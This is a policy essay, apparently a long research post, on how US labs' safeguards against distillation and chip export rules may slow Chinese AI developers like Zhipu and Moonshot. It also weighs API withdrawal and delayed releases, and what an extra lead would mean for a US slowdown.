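Zhipu provides the clearest case of a delay. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, one person told Reuters. On 23 November, Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large, and a jump of that size can cause delays on its own. Nobody has said how many weeks of the delay the safeguards account for.

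Kimi K3.1 Pro is only weak evidence against a large effect. Moonshot introduced it on 23 October, and it reached the level of an American proprietary model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article doesn't name the American model, so it could be a leading model or a lesser one. By the same index, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5, even though Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. This suggests that the number of days between two chosen models depends on much more than access to chips and data.

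Moonshot may also have avoided the defences by distilling from a different model. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, an unconfirmed report by The Information named K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 as models that relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. If the report is true, Moonshot finished K3.1 Pro while OpenAI's model still had weaker safeguards, so K3.1 Pro's quality is weak evidence of what Moonshot can do now that both companies have tightened their safeguards.

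The scores are also inconclusive. EconoTimes puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, but the gap is 18 points in Tom's Hardware's figures. EconoTimes may have used a comparison that predates Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese models' relative position, so part of any apparent decline since the summer is due to the new tests.

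### Separating the chip rule from the safeguards

The November rule on overseas data centres complicates all of this. It took effect on the 19th and covers computing arrangements above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The people who spoke to Reuters and The Information connected the following effects with each cause:

| Company | Linked to safeguards against distillation | Linked to chips |
|---|---|---|
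| Zhipu | Part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date | A further delay to early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Slower development; a switch to Google's and Meta's models | Major releases 12 months or more apart if it loses all overseas computing power |
| DeepSeek | A gap of nine months if distillation stops completely | No figure |

Tom's Hardware attributes Zhipu's delay to chips alone. That is unlikely to explain the missed November release, because the rule came into force in the second half of that month and gave existing operators until February. Some suppliers and customers did react early. Moonshot had already scrapped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. But Reuters' account fits the timing better, because the safeguards had been in place for longer.

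From 2027 the chip rule may have the larger effect. If Moonshot releases a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest one will be six months old on average instead of three. That alone adds three months to its average gap, assuming each model is as close to the leaders at launch as before. The formula from the previous section gives a similar figure of 3.3 months for a developer that loses half its computing power while effective compute grows by 24% a month. Either figure is as large as the loss from a 99% cut in distilled data under the tenfold rule.

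The two restrictions also reinforce each other. A developer with few chips relies more on a teacher model's answers to save computing power, and one that loses access to the teacher model needs more chips to generate its own training data. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic claimed that acting on both could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", but it didn't say how much of that lead would come from restricting distillation. Anthropic benefits from both policies, and the upper end of its range is well above any estimate in the previous section.

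Comparing companies may eventually help to separate the causes. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whom Lin also quotes, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its processors. The loss of American training data is the more likely cause if all four slow down equally, but the rule on overseas chips is the better explanation if Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more. Huawei's chips also cause delays, which will complicate the comparison.

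### Selling only finished products, or releasing models later

A provider that wants to delay rivals longer could stop selling API access to its best models and offer them only in its own applications. It could then control the software that sends each request, limit automation and decide how much of the model's work to display. Lambert thinks developers will do this if distillation becomes an extreme risk, but expects no leading developer to risk giving up its API soon.

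The protection would be incomplete, because a script can type into a chat window and a coding tool has to put its changes on the programmer's computer, where the programmer can copy them. In February, Anthropic didn't say whether the distillers had used its API, its chat application or Claude Code. Limits suited to one person's use would slow collection from each account, but a distiller could again spread the work over thousands of accounts.

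Withdrawing the API would cost Anthropic much more than the 5–7% of revenue that its present safeguards might cost. Every business that has built Claude into its software would have to find another supplier. A hospital group whose records system uses Claude to summarise patients' notes can't replace that with a chat window. It would probably move to a competitor that still has an API, and Lambert notes that Chinese developers already undercut American ones on price. If Anthropic alone withdrew its API, distillers could move to the same competitor. Restricting just the newest model for its first few months would cost less and would protect the answers that followers can't yet get elsewhere.

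A developer can instead delay the release. This doesn't depend on detecting false accounts, because they can't query a model that isn't on sale. The protection lasts little longer than the delay, though, because rivals act quickly once a model is out. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

ChinaTalk's estimates, a gap of seven months to the Americans' public models and nine to their internal ones, allow a rough calculation. Suppose the American companies hold every model for another six months:

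- If Chinese developers depend entirely on public models, they stay seven months behind those models and fall 15 months behind the internal ones.
- If they would progress just as fast without any American models, the gap to the internal ones stays at nine months. They are then only one month behind anything a customer can buy.

The truth is probably in between, since distillation supplies only part of the Chinese developers' progress. ChinaTalk expects longer delays to preserve or perhaps widen the gap to the internal models. It accepts that the American companies would lose money, but argues that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers. In the second case, though, at least some of it probably would, because customers could choose a cheaper Chinese model that is almost as good as the American one.

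Delaying a model's release also harms customers. A security team that could have used the new model to find flaws in a bank's software has to wait six months, while the developer's own staff already have it. That is a serious drawback if the only aim is to stop distillation. The delay is easier to justify if the developer needs the time for safety testing anyway, because preventing distillation then doesn't make customers wait any longer.

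Delays and closed products work well only if all the leading developers adopt them. A developer that delayed alone would lose customers, and rivals that rely on distillation would learn from whichever company released first. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any government intervention to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs". They also want existing AI to keep spreading quickly, which counts against withdrawing API access altogether.

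### What the months mean for a leader that slows down

The months withheld now figure in the argument over whether American developers can slow down without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He warned that if US companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

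On this view, each month withheld gives the leaders more time to develop slowly. Suppose they are seven months ahead and halve their pace while the followers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. If restrictions first widen it by 1.6 months, as the 90% cut does under the tenfold rule, it lasts a little over 17, so a modest restriction would allow about three more months of half-speed development. Those months also matter more if progress is accelerating, and thezvi writes that the months in the gap between Chinese and American models "are denser now".

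The calculation assumes that followers keep their pace when the leaders slow down, which is doubtful if much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders. Today's gap is a poor guide to the gap that would exist during the slowdown, which is the one that matters. mtslive, in *America First*, argues that developers who depend on American models may race to keep up but be unable to take the lead once those models stop improving. 80,000 Hours draws a similar conclusion from Chinese models' lag of six and a half months, and thinks it weakens the claim that the United States can't slow down because China won't.

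Their argument is stronger about overtaking than about catching up. If Anthropic paused development, its existing models would stay on sale, and Moonshot could keep learning from them until it had nearly caught up. To overtake Anthropic, it would then have to find further improvements itself, with far fewer chips. Restrictions on API access would slow Moonshot while it was catching up but have little effect after that.

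This also means that supporters of a slowdown can't count the benefit of distillation twice. If the restrictions work, Chinese developers fall further behind but learn to manage without American models' outputs, so a later slowdown by the leaders would hold them back less. If the restrictions fail, the gap is smaller but the followers remain dependent. A leader gains from either the wider gap or the followers' dependence, so adding 6.5 months for blocked distillation to an allowance for that dependence would overstate how long it could safely slow down.

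ChinaTalk points out that leaders who slowed down by giving up a large share of their computing power would lose less ground than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. Under the formula from the previous section, if the American advantage fell from 16-fold to eightfold, the lead due to compute alone would shrink from 13 months to 9.8. Withholding 1.6 months of distillation would make up for half of that loss.

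Qian doubts that any such number will persuade Washington. On a recent visit there, several people told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give one either. It recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible".

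She thinks the obstacle is anxiety about China more than measurements of its models. People who accept that Chinese models are months behind still worry that China's talent, electricity or data will soon let it catch up, and she considers these fears exaggerated. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Abundant electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. If she is right, officials would try to preserve an extra two months of lead rather than use the time. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has already argued that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours.

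Qian's evidence is a series of conversations and public statements, so it can't show how officials would behave with a lead twice as large. But a government could test its own intentions by naming a figure in advance. Fist and colleagues would instead tie a slowdown to specified thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They still want a longer lead over China, both to gain time to manage those risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm, so delaying Chinese developers by more months wouldn't by itself commit the United States to using that time to slow down.
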